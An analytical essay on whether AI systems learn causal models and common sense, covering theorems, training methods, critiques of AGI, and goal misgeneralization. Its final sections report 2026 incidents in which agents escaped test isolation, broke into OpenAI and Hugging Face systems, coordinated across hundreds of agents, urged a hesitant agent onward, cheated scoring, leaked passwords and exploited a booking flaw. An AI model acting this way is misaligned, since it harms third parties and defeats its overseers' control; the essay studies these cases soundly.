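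Even this large set leaves out some of the novelty that people worry about, such as changes in which cases get recorded and shifts that add new variables to the environment, like a device that nobody had installed before.

The tester must also know the payoff. Suppose the agent earns 2 for correctly guessing "running" and only 1 for correctly guessing "not running". It will then guess "running" whenever the probability is above 1/3, and will first flip at q = 0.37. A tester who assumed equal payoffs would calculate 0.5/0.37, or about 1.35, and would notice the mistake because no probability can be above 1. The second lottery would give about 0.48 instead of 0.3, which is just as wrong but looks plausible. This is a serious obstacle to using the method on a chatbot, because nobody can write down a payoff function that describes what months of training on text and ratings have produced.

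The method also requires the tester to supply the list of variables, so it can't reveal that an agent divides up the world in some other way. And the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, because an agent that always does best by pressing the same button needs no causal model.

### Decisions that change the environment

In the original theorems, the agent's decision affects the payoff but nothing else on which the payoff depends. This assumption suits a program that labels X-rays or guesses about pumps, but not a self-driving car, which affects the traffic around it, or most of the agents that people worry about. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) did so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. "Mediation" means that the decision affects the payoff through the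 environment.

Ceriscioli and Mohan illustrate the problem with an agent that controls a lawn sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and either rain or the sprinkler can wet the grass. The agent is rewarded for wet grass and penalised for using water. In the workshop version of their work, they assume that the tester already knows what the decision directly affects, what else affects those things, and the probabilities involved. The tester therefore has to know how sprinklers and rain wet grass, and can then work out from the agent's decisions how the month affects the rain.

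This is a considerable limitation, because the effect of the agent's own action is the causal knowledge that matters most for acting, and in this version the tester supplies it instead of recovering it from the agent's behaviour. The proof for this version also covers only perfect agents, and Ceriscioli and Mohan leave agents with some regret to future work.

Their method extends to tasks with many steps if the causal relations stay the same over time. They give the example of a farm where these relations change, because irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but not in the rainy season, when the soil is already soaked. A tester who examined only two rainy days would conclude that irrigation doesn't affect soil moisture.

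### Agents that can reach many goals

People usually want an AI agent to carry out new tasks in a familiar environment, not one task in every possible environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for this case. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P. A goal can be either a sequence of up to n steps, such as going to the workshop, picking up a tool and fixing a machine, or a choice between such sequences.

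Suppose that for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent with goals of 51 steps. For an agent that succeeds half as often, the same bound holds with goals of 101 steps. Even an agent that often fails therefore needs accurate knowledge of the environment for long tasks.

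The proof again relies on finding the point at which a choice flips. Suppose that pushing a door opens it 70 per cent of the time, and that an agent will push it ten times. We let the agent choose whether to aim for the door opening more than k times or at most k times. It should choose "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7, from which we can infer that the door opens roughly two times in three. More pushes would give a more precise estimate.

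Richens and colleagues also proved that this result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent can choose perfectly, but its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a system which only has to get its next action right must have learned a world model, though it may have.

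The agents in this experiment learned, unlike those in the 2024 simulation. Richens and colleagues trained them on random movements through an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach longer goals. A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

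An agent can know what its actions lead to without having a full causal model. Suppose pressing a button usually turns on both a lamp and a pump. An agent that knows how often each combination occurs can plan for any goal involving the two, without knowing whether the lamp starts the pump or the pump lights the lamp. If somebody unscrews the bulb, the agent will need to know this to predict whether the pump will still start. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

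Both kinds of model also stop at the second rung of the ladder of causation, so in general they don't settle counterfactual questions.

### Holding a model and using it

These theorems all show that someone could work out a model from the agent's choices. They don't show whether the agent itself contains anything like a model that it consults. A printed card could carry the instruction "Guess 'not running' if q is below 5/9, and 'running' if it is above". A tester could recover the probability 0.9 from this card, but the card doesn't reason about pumps. Somebody who knew the machine, or who had tried many lotteries, wrote the right answers on it.

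A card listing what to do under every shift in a large environment would be impossibly long, so a system of limited size that copes with all of them probably computes its choices from something more compact. This argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the proofs. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The term "world model" adds to the confusion because researchers apply it to many different things, including video generators, learned simulators and programs that predict the results of actions (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). The printed card contains a small piece of a world model if the term broadly means information from which someone could compute consequences, but not if it means a part of the system that does the computing.

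To find out whether a system uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and others on a network that predicted legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board among the network's internal numbers, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is evidence that the network used the representation, which behaviour alone could not provide. But the experiment covered only one board game, and later work by Vafa and colleagues showed that a network can predict legal moves correctly from a representation of the board that is partly wrong.

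These theorems therefore don't prove that today's language models have causal models. Neither Richens and Everitt nor Richens and colleagues show that any AI system in general use meets the theorems' conditions, and a tester could try only a tiny fraction of the required shifts. The theorems also don't guarantee that more training will produce such a system. Richens and Everitt point out that training across many environments rewards an agent for learning a causal model, but that the agent can't learn one if its data don't determine it.

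### What an agent without a causal model gets wrong

The contrapositive of Richens and Everitt's theorem is easier to apply to the dispute over AI. Under the same assumptions, if an agent's policy does not contain an approximate causal model, its regret is high under at least one shift.

An agent can perform well for years under normal conditions without revealing such a defect, as the machine with the lamp shows. Suppose the lamp starts the pump, but the agent wrongly believes that the lamp is only a sign. It expects the pump to run 60 per cent of the time whatever anyone does to the lamp, so it always guesses "running". That is the best guess under normal conditions and when somebody switches the lamp on, but when somebody switches the lamp off, it is right only 30 per cent of the time.

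The theorem doesn't show which shift will cause the failure, how often the failure will occur or how much harm it will do. An agent could lack a causal model of something that never changes in practice and still do its job well.

A failure also doesn't prove that a system lacks a causal model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned how its environment works and still choose badly because it makes planning mistakes. The language models that recommended walking to the car wash failed in a similar way.

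The theorem connects two claims in Gärdenfors's position that looked separate, that AI systems don't grasp cause and effect and that they can't cope with novelty. If a system doesn't grasp cause and effect, then on tasks that meet the theorem's assumptions, some change in conditions will make it choose badly, which is the milder form of the second claim. If a future system chose well under a wide range of such changes, we could no longer maintain that it had learned only patterns, with no information about what causes what.

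## Ways of teaching a system causal reasoning

To answer a causal question from scratch, a system has to choose the variables, find out which affects which, and calculate the answer. Researchers have tried several ways of teaching this, but most cover only some of these steps.

### More text and larger models

Developers can keep training larger language models on more text, which has worked better than critics expected. GPT-4, for instance, could follow the chains of invented causes that GPT-3 could not, although nobody had designed it for causal reasoning. Larger models also seem less prone to seeing causes where there are none. Zhao and colleagues report that this error can be worse in models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, which seem to learn mainly what an answer should look like.

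But more text has the same faults as earlier text, including the bias towards mentioning causes. Training also rewards a model as much for predicting a false causal claim as for predicting a true one, if people write both. Zhao and colleagues report that models did well at picking the cause of an event in a passage of a few sentences, but their accuracy fell sharply on CRAB, a test in which they had to judge how strongly one event contributed to another. Text also cannot supply causal facts that nobody has discovered yet.

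### Practice in simulated worlds

Language models get little direct practice in causal reasoning because the correct answers are hard to get. Trials are expensive, and nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug. A computer can easily show this kind of alternative in a simulated world by running it again with one thing changed. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) used such worlds for training.

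1. A language model writes a structural causal model with one variable as a short computer program. It then adds one variable at a time, up to ten, while ordinary software checks that each version runs and contains no causal loops.
2. The software generates questions about interventions and counterfactuals, and runs the world to find the answers.
3. The model in training reads the world's program and attempts the questions. The researchers keep its correct solutions and train it further on those.
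4. The training begins with worlds of two variables and moves on to four, six and eight.

The variables have meaningless four-letter names, so the model can't answer from general knowledge. Suppose a hidden coin sets "wexo" to 0 or 1, and "plor" is 1 if exactly one of wexo and a second hidden coin is 1. Given that wexo was 1 and plor was 0, what would plor have been if wexo had been 0? The second coin must have been 1, so plor would have been 1.

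Astorga and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, and tested it on new nonsense worlds and on worlds with medical variables, which it had never trained on. An answer counted as correct only if every variable in it was right.

| Model | Nonsense worlds (%) | Medical worlds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 14.7 | 18.3 |
| The same model after training | 39.2 | 31.1 |
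| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7 | 60.9 |

The training helped more than using a model twice as large, and it brought a tiny model close to GPT-5.5 on nonsense worlds. With the same number of questions, training on worlds of rising difficulty gave better results than training on only easy or only hard ones. The medical results are less impressive, because Qwen3, a newer and slightly larger model without the special training, easily beat the trained one.

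Training also improved the model's performance on problems that other researchers had written. On ASIA, a well-known small model of lung disease, the trained model's score rose from 4 to 15.5 per cent. But the share of questions it got right at least once in several attempts rose only from 22 to 23.5 per cent. On that test, the training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach occasionally.

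The method doesn't need a stronger model as teacher. A 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much from worlds it wrote itself as from worlds written by GPT-5. But Astorga and colleagues expect the gains to be limited, since a model can practise only on the kinds of mechanism that appear in its worlds. Variety in the worlds seems to matter. When a conventional program generated them from one simple logical rule, the average counterfactual score on four outside tests rose only from 10.8 per cent to about 12 per cent, whereas it rose to 18.2 per cent with worlds written by a language model.

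The main limit is that each question includes the full program of the world, so the network learns to calculate with a causal model it is given, but not to find one. The worlds also contain no hidden confounders, so the training includes nothing like the careful habits that misled the researcher with the vitamin records. Astorga and colleagues don't claim that the trained network contains a causal model. The network may have learned patterns that fail once the mechanisms change.

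### Learning to experiment from other people's records

Finding out which variables affect which usually takes experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn how to experiment from records of someone else's experiments, without running its own.

Researchers have argued that an AI system can, in principle, learn causal reasoning by imitating records of an expert's experiments. In their example, the expert always changes each variable once, observes what happens, and then uses the results to reach a goal. An imitator can learn the experiments by rote because the sequence is always the same. By repeating them in an unfamiliar system, it gets the information it needs about that system. It must still learn how the expert used the results to make a choice, but the records contain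 many examples.

In one experiment, a network learned to copy an expert's actions in systems of five variables, A to E, whose connections changed every time. In the training records, D never affected E. The researchers then tested the network on systems where D was the main influence on E, and told it to make E as large as possible. It came close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. Repetition of the training data can't explain this result, since no record contained the connection from D to E that the network discovered and used.

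Explanations in the records made a large difference. In another task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture. During training the rewarded object was always unique in all three, so the networks could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape, and explanations mentioning the other features had the corresponding effect. Lampinen and colleagues also gave Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text, a version of the task in words. After four worked examples in which two of the features mattered, it could find out by experiment that the third feature mattered in a new case, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

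Lampinen and colleagues offer this as a correction to Pearl's older argument, because text can contain causal information. Pearl soon revised the argument himself for much the same reason. Lampinen and colleagues still expect AI systems to do better if they also practise for themselves. The causal systems in their experiments were small and had no feedback loops, and they picked the worked examples that gave Chinchilla the best scores.

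The expert's routine fails on the ACED benchmark, because the agent has too few experiments to test every control. Leading models of 2026 failed most of the repairs, though they had presumably read many reports of experiments. Choosing a few good experiments out of many is harder than working through a list, and it's unclear how much of that skill a system can learn by reading.

### Finding the variables in raw data

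The methods described so far rely on a person to specify the variables. Raw data does not come divided into variables this way. A camera image consists of millions of pixels, and no single pixel represents an object such as a lamp. Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover the underlying variables and their causal connections from raw data such as images. Networks that learn from video, such as V-JEPA, also form internal variables, but their training does not require these to correspond to separate causes.

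Recovering hidden causes from data can be difficult, as a small example shows. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two unrelated causes, each following the same bell curve around zero. We can't see them, but two sensors show X₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and X₂ = Z₁ − Z₂. Because the causes follow the same bell curve, the sensor readings are also unrelated to each other. The data therefore look exactly as they would if each sensor measured a separate cause, and more readings would not help us tell the two cases apart.

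If someone holds Z₁ fixed, the readings still vary but their sum, X₁ + X₂ = 2Z₁, stays constant, so we can infer that half the sum is a variable in its own right. More generally, *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reports that when sensors mix the hidden variables linearly, one clean intervention on each variable is enough to recover the causal model, and in the worst case that many are necessary.

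Other assumptions can replace interventions. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes how changes between environments can help if one restricts what may change. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves that if each hidden variable has separate categories and each measurement depends on only a few of these variables, one can almost always recover the variables and their causal diagram, except for the variables' names. Without any assumptions, exact recovery is generally impossible, according to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026).

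Methods for causal representation learning have performed poorly in practice. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built an optical experiment whose causes they controlled, and tested whether several leading methods could find those causes in the measurements. None did so consistently. Most failed even on data from a simpler simulation, so the complications of real light and sensors can't fully explain the failures. Such checks are rare because, as *CausalVerse* (2025) points out, no real-world database has a known causal structure. *CausalVerse* offers realistic simulated scenes instead.

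Language models largely avoid this problem because human vocabulary already divides the world into things such as lamps, pumps and patients. Existing words don't help, however, when the important variable has no name yet.

### Pairing a language model with a causal calculator

A language model can also leave the calculation to other software. It uses the question and its stored knowledge to propose a causal diagram, then passes the diagram to a program that works out which formula applies and computes the answer from data. In effect, the model does the job of the staff who entered knowledge into Cyc by hand. This division of work suits language models because they can supply many causal facts but calculate unreliably. Several of them did better on CausalPitfalls when they could run code.

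Suppose a town uses a lottery to give half of 10,000 applicants a place in an exercise class, and later asks an AI system whether the class prevents heart disease. The records show who joined, who was fit a year after the class began, and who developed heart disease. The question leaves out the lottery and the timing of the fitness test.

| | Fit | Unfit |
|---|---|---|
| Joined | 4,000 people, 10% ill | 1,000 people, 30% ill |
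| Did not join | 1,000 people, 10% ill | 4,000 people, 30% ill |

In the correct diagram, the class makes people fit and fitness protects the heart. No arrow points to the class, so the calculator can compare the groups directly. Of the 5,000 people who joined, 700 (14 per cent) became ill, compared with 26 per cent of the others, so the class lowers the risk by 12 percentage points.

But the language model may assume, quite sensibly, that fit people are keener on exercise classes, and draw the arrow from fitness to the class. Fitness now looks like a confounder, and the calculator correctly applies the formula for that case:

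P(ill | do(class)) = P(ill | class, fit) × P(fit) + P(ill | class, unfit) × P(unfit) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2

The result for people outside the class is also 0.2, so the calculator gives an effect of zero for the class. With 10,000 people, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the answer looks reliable, but it is off by 12 points. More records would not reveal the mistake, because both diagrams fit the table perfectly.

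The route therefore moves the risk of error from the arithmetic to the diagram. A person can look at the diagram and ask when the fitness test took place, whereas a bare answer from a language model offers nothing to check. A cautious system could run the calculation with each plausible diagram and report that the effect is between nothing and 12 points, depending on whether the test came first.

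It is hard to say how often models get the diagram right. The closest evidence comes from Astorga and colleagues, who had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 turn three existing descriptions into working causal models. Building them step by step, it produced a correct version in 52 of 100 trials for a scale of stroke severity, 74 for a small cancer model and 84 for ASIA. Those descriptions stated the structure, so Qwen2.5 only had to translate it. It is also a small model, and current ones should do better. In the town's case, however, the text left out the missing fact, so even a better model would have had to notice the gap and ask about it.

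### Whether every route must fail

Some critics think this effort is pointless because no computer could ever match human intelligence. The best-known version of this argument comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that no machine could fully master human conversation. Their latest version, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), covers minds and societies in general. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that people can't construct adequate models of systems so complex. Learning from data doesn't help, in their view, because the behaviour of such systems never settles into a pattern that a sample could represent.

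The technical idea behind this is ergodicity. A process is ergodic when the average over time for one part of it matches the average over all its parts at one moment. In a bottle of still water, for example, a single molecule would, over a long enough time, spend equal time in every part of the bottle, so its history would give the same picture as a snapshot of all the molecules. Gärdenfors says more loosely that in an ergodic system, the data we collect eventually become representative of how the system behaves.

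Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of the opposite from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies your money by 1.5 or by 0.6. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply your money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, players who began with 100 euros have on average about 13,000 euros, while the typical player has about 50 cents. A few enormous winners produce the average, so it is no use for judging your own prospects.

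The mathematical guarantees of machine learning hold only if the data a system handles in use resemble its training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that data about human behaviour never will, so good results in training do not guarantee good results in use.

This argument has gaps. The gamble is not ergodic, yet we have just modelled it in a few lines, so a lack of ergodicity alone can't make a system impossible to model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is a simple case and say that real complex systems are different, but then their argument must depend on some other property of those systems. Gärdenfors, who is on their side, thinks they are probably right that most natural systems are not ergodic, but says they "cannot prove this". He suggests that an insect's behaviour might be fully describable even if its cells are not.

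The lack of a guarantee also doesn't imply impossibility. People build causal models partly to handle data that don't resemble the past. When the government gave everyone the vitamin pill, no earlier record described such a population, but anyone who knew the mechanism could predict the result. Such predictions work only while the mechanism stays the same, and in societies it often changes.

The most common reply is that people can't predict complex systems either. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, argues that if coping with hurricanes and stock market crashes requires an adequate model of them, people don't cope, and that if flawed approximations are enough, they may be enough for a machine too. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes the same point about self-driving cars. Landgrebe and Smith demand that these be as reliable as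 a mathematical proof, but Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't that reliable, and that a car that has fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. He adds that Landgrebe and Smith's argument covers only the kinds of mathematics we know today.

The reply shows that exact prediction is the wrong standard, but it doesn't show that a computer can do whatever people do instead. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain responds adequately to such situations without preparation or a mathematical model, and that this ability is intelligence. They don't think anything non-physical is involved, but they argue that nobody could ever measure and write down the workings of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles.

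That would rule out a copy of a particular brain. Simon answers that building an intelligent system is a different task, just as one can simulate a realistic hurricane without being able to forecast where the next one will land. The claim about preparation also seems doubtful. Evolution and childhood prepared every human brain using only samples of the past. If those samples were enough to produce a brain that copes with new situations, a machine can't be ruled out just because it too has only samples.

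Landgrebe and Smith predict that if testers constantly renew their material and keep it out of training, machines will fail on whatever is missing from their training data. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 come fairly close to such a test, and GPT-6 Astra's success on them counts against the prediction. Landgrebe and Smith, however, are talking about a world whose rules shift. A fairer test would change the rules mid-game without warning and compare how many moves people and AI systems need to recover.

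## Judging whether missing common sense makes AI safe

An AI system that recommends walking to the car wash hardly looks like a threat to humanity, and some people conclude from such blunders that AI will not be one for a long time. Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, criticises this reasoning, which he finds in the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the psychologist Steven Pinker, among others. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

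1. Today's AI systems make mistakes that no sensible person would make.
2. These mistakes show that the systems lack common sense.
3. AGI needs common sense, so it is a long way off.
4. Only AGI could take control of the world from people.
5. We can therefore dismiss fears of a takeover.

Gärdenfors comes close to this argument in his interview. According to Lund University, he thinks AGI is a long way off because even the most advanced systems are very specialised. His separate reason for confidence is that people can switch the systems off.

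Häggström accepts that the mistakes happen. One of his examples is an automatic camera that was supposed to follow the ball in a football match but followed a linesman's bald head instead. He objects to what people infer from such cases. One could add that even if AGI is decades away, we can ignore it for now only if preparing for it would take less time.

### Failures until the last moment

Häggström says that "common sense" tends to be a label for whatever people still do better than machines. AGI would by definition have no such gaps, but until it arrives, critics can always find something that AI does badly and call it a lack of common sense.

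His conclusion that such failures don't show AGI to be far off seems right. We would almost certainly find some silly mistakes whether AGI were two years away or forty, so we learn very little from finding one. We learn more from how common the mistakes are and how quickly they are disappearing. The rapid rise in SimpleBench scores since 2024 is better evidence than a single mistake, though it concerns only one set of trick questions.

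Häggström's remark about the label is less fair. We can define common sense as what nearly all adults know, without mentioning machines. Gärdenfors also gave definite examples, such as sarcasm, and GPT-4's success with irony counts against him. Häggström's complaint applies to critics who pick a new example whenever machines master the old one, but not to those who stick to a list, because their claim can turn out to be false.

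### Whether danger requires every human ability

Häggström also rejects the premise that only AGI could take over, which he calls "implicit and unwarranted" in the book-chapter version of his essay (Häggström, 2022). People are better at following a football and computers are better at chess, so neither has all the abilities of the other. He thinks the football example is no more convincing as evidence that AI lacks common sense than chess is as evidence that people lack it.

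This comparison is slightly uneven, since people run the world without being especially good at chess. Häggström recognises this and doubts that skill at board games would help much in taking power. He prefers the term "prepotent AI", from the researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger, for systems that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. A system could meet that definition and still be bad at tracking a football.

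But Häggström doesn't list all the abilities needed to take power, so he hasn't shown that common sense isn't one of them. A system that tried to take power would have to anticipate how officials, soldiers and engineers would react, which depends largely on everyday knowledge about people. His reply doesn't show that the premise is false, but it leaves the premise unproven, and that is enough to defeat the argument because nobody can safely dismiss a danger using an unproven premise.

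### The Sokoban solver and the corner

Häggström uses Sokoban to show that great skill is possible without common sense. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there. Human players soon notice this. Häggström writes that an AI system reached superhuman ability "apparently" without this insight. He adds that nobody has clearly explained why the same could not happen with a bigger task, such as taking over the world.

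The first of the two sources he cites is *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2021). The researchers took 225 puzzles that four leading programs had failed to solve. A neural network practised on versions of these puzzles with fewer boxes and on about 3,100 other puzzles, and a search program used the network's suggestions to look ahead. Together they solved 179 of the 225. One solution takes 210 steps, and Feng and colleagues estimate that the best specialised program would have needed 682 days to find it.

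The main text of the paper reports no test of what the network knew about corners. If anything, it suggests that the network had relevant knowledge, since Feng and colleagues think it had learned "valuable general Sokoban knowledge". They compared their system with other programs, not with human players, so the paper does not establish that the system was superhuman.

Both claims come from Häggström's other source, the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In it, Selman, a co-author of the paper, says that the network "never conceptualized the notion of a corner". He says it learned about each corner separately, and only if it had seen a box pushed into that corner. His students were sceptical until they tested it. He gives no figures and does not say exactly which network they tested.

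An earlier paper, *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2020), gives the danger of corners as an example of knowledge that a system can learn from one puzzle and apply to others. Each network in that paper trained on a single maze, where it could have managed by learning the corners one by one. The later network solved puzzles in many different mazes, so it would be more surprising if it had no general idea of a corner.

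Häggström was therefore right to write "apparently", because the claim rests on what one of the system's makers said about an experiment without published results. Later Sokoban-playing systems may not have the same gap. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game without a separate search program or an explicit model of the rules. They could read from its internal numbers where it was going to push the boxes, and change its behaviour by altering them. In one case it considered an obvious route that would not work, then formed a longer one. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes a language-model agent that wrote itself a rule never to trap boxes between walls or other boxes.

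Still, if Selman's account is right, one system was highly skilled but had a gap that any beginner would notice. This shows the combination is possible, but not that it would work outside a puzzle.

### The best reply for the tool view

Such gaps matter unusually little in Sokoban. The researchers gave the system the exact rules, so its search program could run 1,600 simulations before each push. The system could also fail any number of times, and the researchers generated 10,000 simpler versions of each hard puzzle for it to practice on. A system trying to seize power would have no exact rules to use in simulations, and it couldn't start over after a mistake.

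The Sokoban network in the earlier paper estimated its distance from a solution well when the position resembled those in its training, but less well when the researchers scattered the boxes at random. It also got worse at the easy versions of a puzzle as it moved on to harder ones. Feng and colleagues contrast this with chess players, who don't start losing to beginners when they become grandmasters.

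Errors also accumulate over long plans. Suppose a plan has 200 steps, the system has a 0.99 probability of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the plan. The chance of success is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If the system notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the chance rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. Even without repairs, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 94 per cent of the time. But copies of the same system are likely to have the same gaps, so their attempts would not be independent, and each failure could alert people.

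Selman also gives the tool view some support. He expects superintelligence to excel at mathematics and science, but doubts that it would have much better answers than people to political problems such as income inequality, or win every debate. If taking power depends on these abilities, brilliance at programming may not be enough. He is less reassuring about the gaps in common sense, since he could not say whether researchers would close them in two years or in twenty.

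This reply makes a takeover by a system with large gaps in common sense look less likely than the Sokoban example suggests. It is much less reassuring about smaller harms, because a plan may do damage at step 30 before it fails at step 150.

### How a gap can cause harm

Some gaps in common sense make a system dangerous rather than helpless. The classic example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and rewarded it only for touching the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the far end.

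The agent could not learn from training whether the reward depended on reaching the coin or reaching the far end, because the two always went together. The vitamin records were ambiguous in the same way, since they fitted both the pill world and the habit world. Moving the coin was an intervention that separated the two goals. A human player would have guessed that the coin mattered, because people know what coins in games are for.

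*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the new levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so nearly all of these successes may have been luck.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish between an agent that loses its abilities in new conditions and one that keeps them but pursues the wrong goal. The first can cause accidents through incompetence, while the second can use its skills to bring about results nobody wanted. CoinRun shows that strange mistakes are not always signs of incompetence, contrary to the common sense argument.

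In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up a key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent had no use for the extra keys, but it usually collected them all before opening the remaining chests because it had learned to treat keys as a goal rather than a means.

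These were small games, and the problem was easy to fix once someone noticed it. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. But designers have to know which correlation to break, and in more complicated tasks they may not notice it until something goes wrong.

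A gap in common sense can also cause harm when the goal is fine. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an AI assistant that was checking proposed changes to a company's software. In ten sessions over three weeks, it sent a file containing passwords to an outside AI service. It later described this as a mistake and recommended changing the passwords, so it seems to have had the relevant knowledge without applying it, like the models that failed the car wash question. However, the project's instructions had directed the assistant to the file, and the account comes from a security company with products to sell.

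### What agents did without authorisation in 2026

The most serious evidence comes from agents that broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during internal cybersecurity tests in July, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

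Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report.

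Mistakes in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible to solve. The agents could produce the required answer by a shortcut, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The program did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not improve their scores.

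The agents therefore did harm because they were wrong about what determined their score. This resembles CoinRun, except that the agents got their belief from the published description of the test, and OpenAI was using a different version. A sensible person could have made the same mistake about the scoring, but would probably not have broken into another company's systems because of it.

OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat became more common during one training run, and that the training rewarded them. It thinks this may have contributed to the incident. A score is supposed to mean the system solved the task, just as reaching the far end in CoinRun usually meant reaching the coin. If a system can get the score another way, training may teach it to do that instead.

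### Whether people were to blame

A defender of the tool view can argue that people caused the incident by setting up the tests badly. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. There was also no obvious malice, and a Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

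On the threat view, the absence of malice is not reassuring, because agents can do serious damage just by pursuing a task too persistently. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and probably unauthorised, but took part anyway. One paused because of this, but another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company regarded the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security.

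Bad test design explains why the agents were stuck and had the opportunity to break into other systems, but it doesn't fully explain why they did so, because similar incidents have reportedly happened during ordinary tasks. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report of at least four more incidents involving OpenAI's systems, one of them during simple requests for data. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports that an agent in Australia found the class full and exploited a flaw in the booking system to jump the queue. A person with ordinary common sense would have reported that the class was full.

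According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. These reports show that such behaviour occurs, but not how often, because nobody has published a count of the ordinary tasks that agents completed without trouble.

A later case fits the tool view better. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a second-hand account in Russian, describes an October experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. Its staff gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 agents then tried to get confidential information from the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The staff had created the pressure on purpose, although they had not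 told the agents to attack anything.

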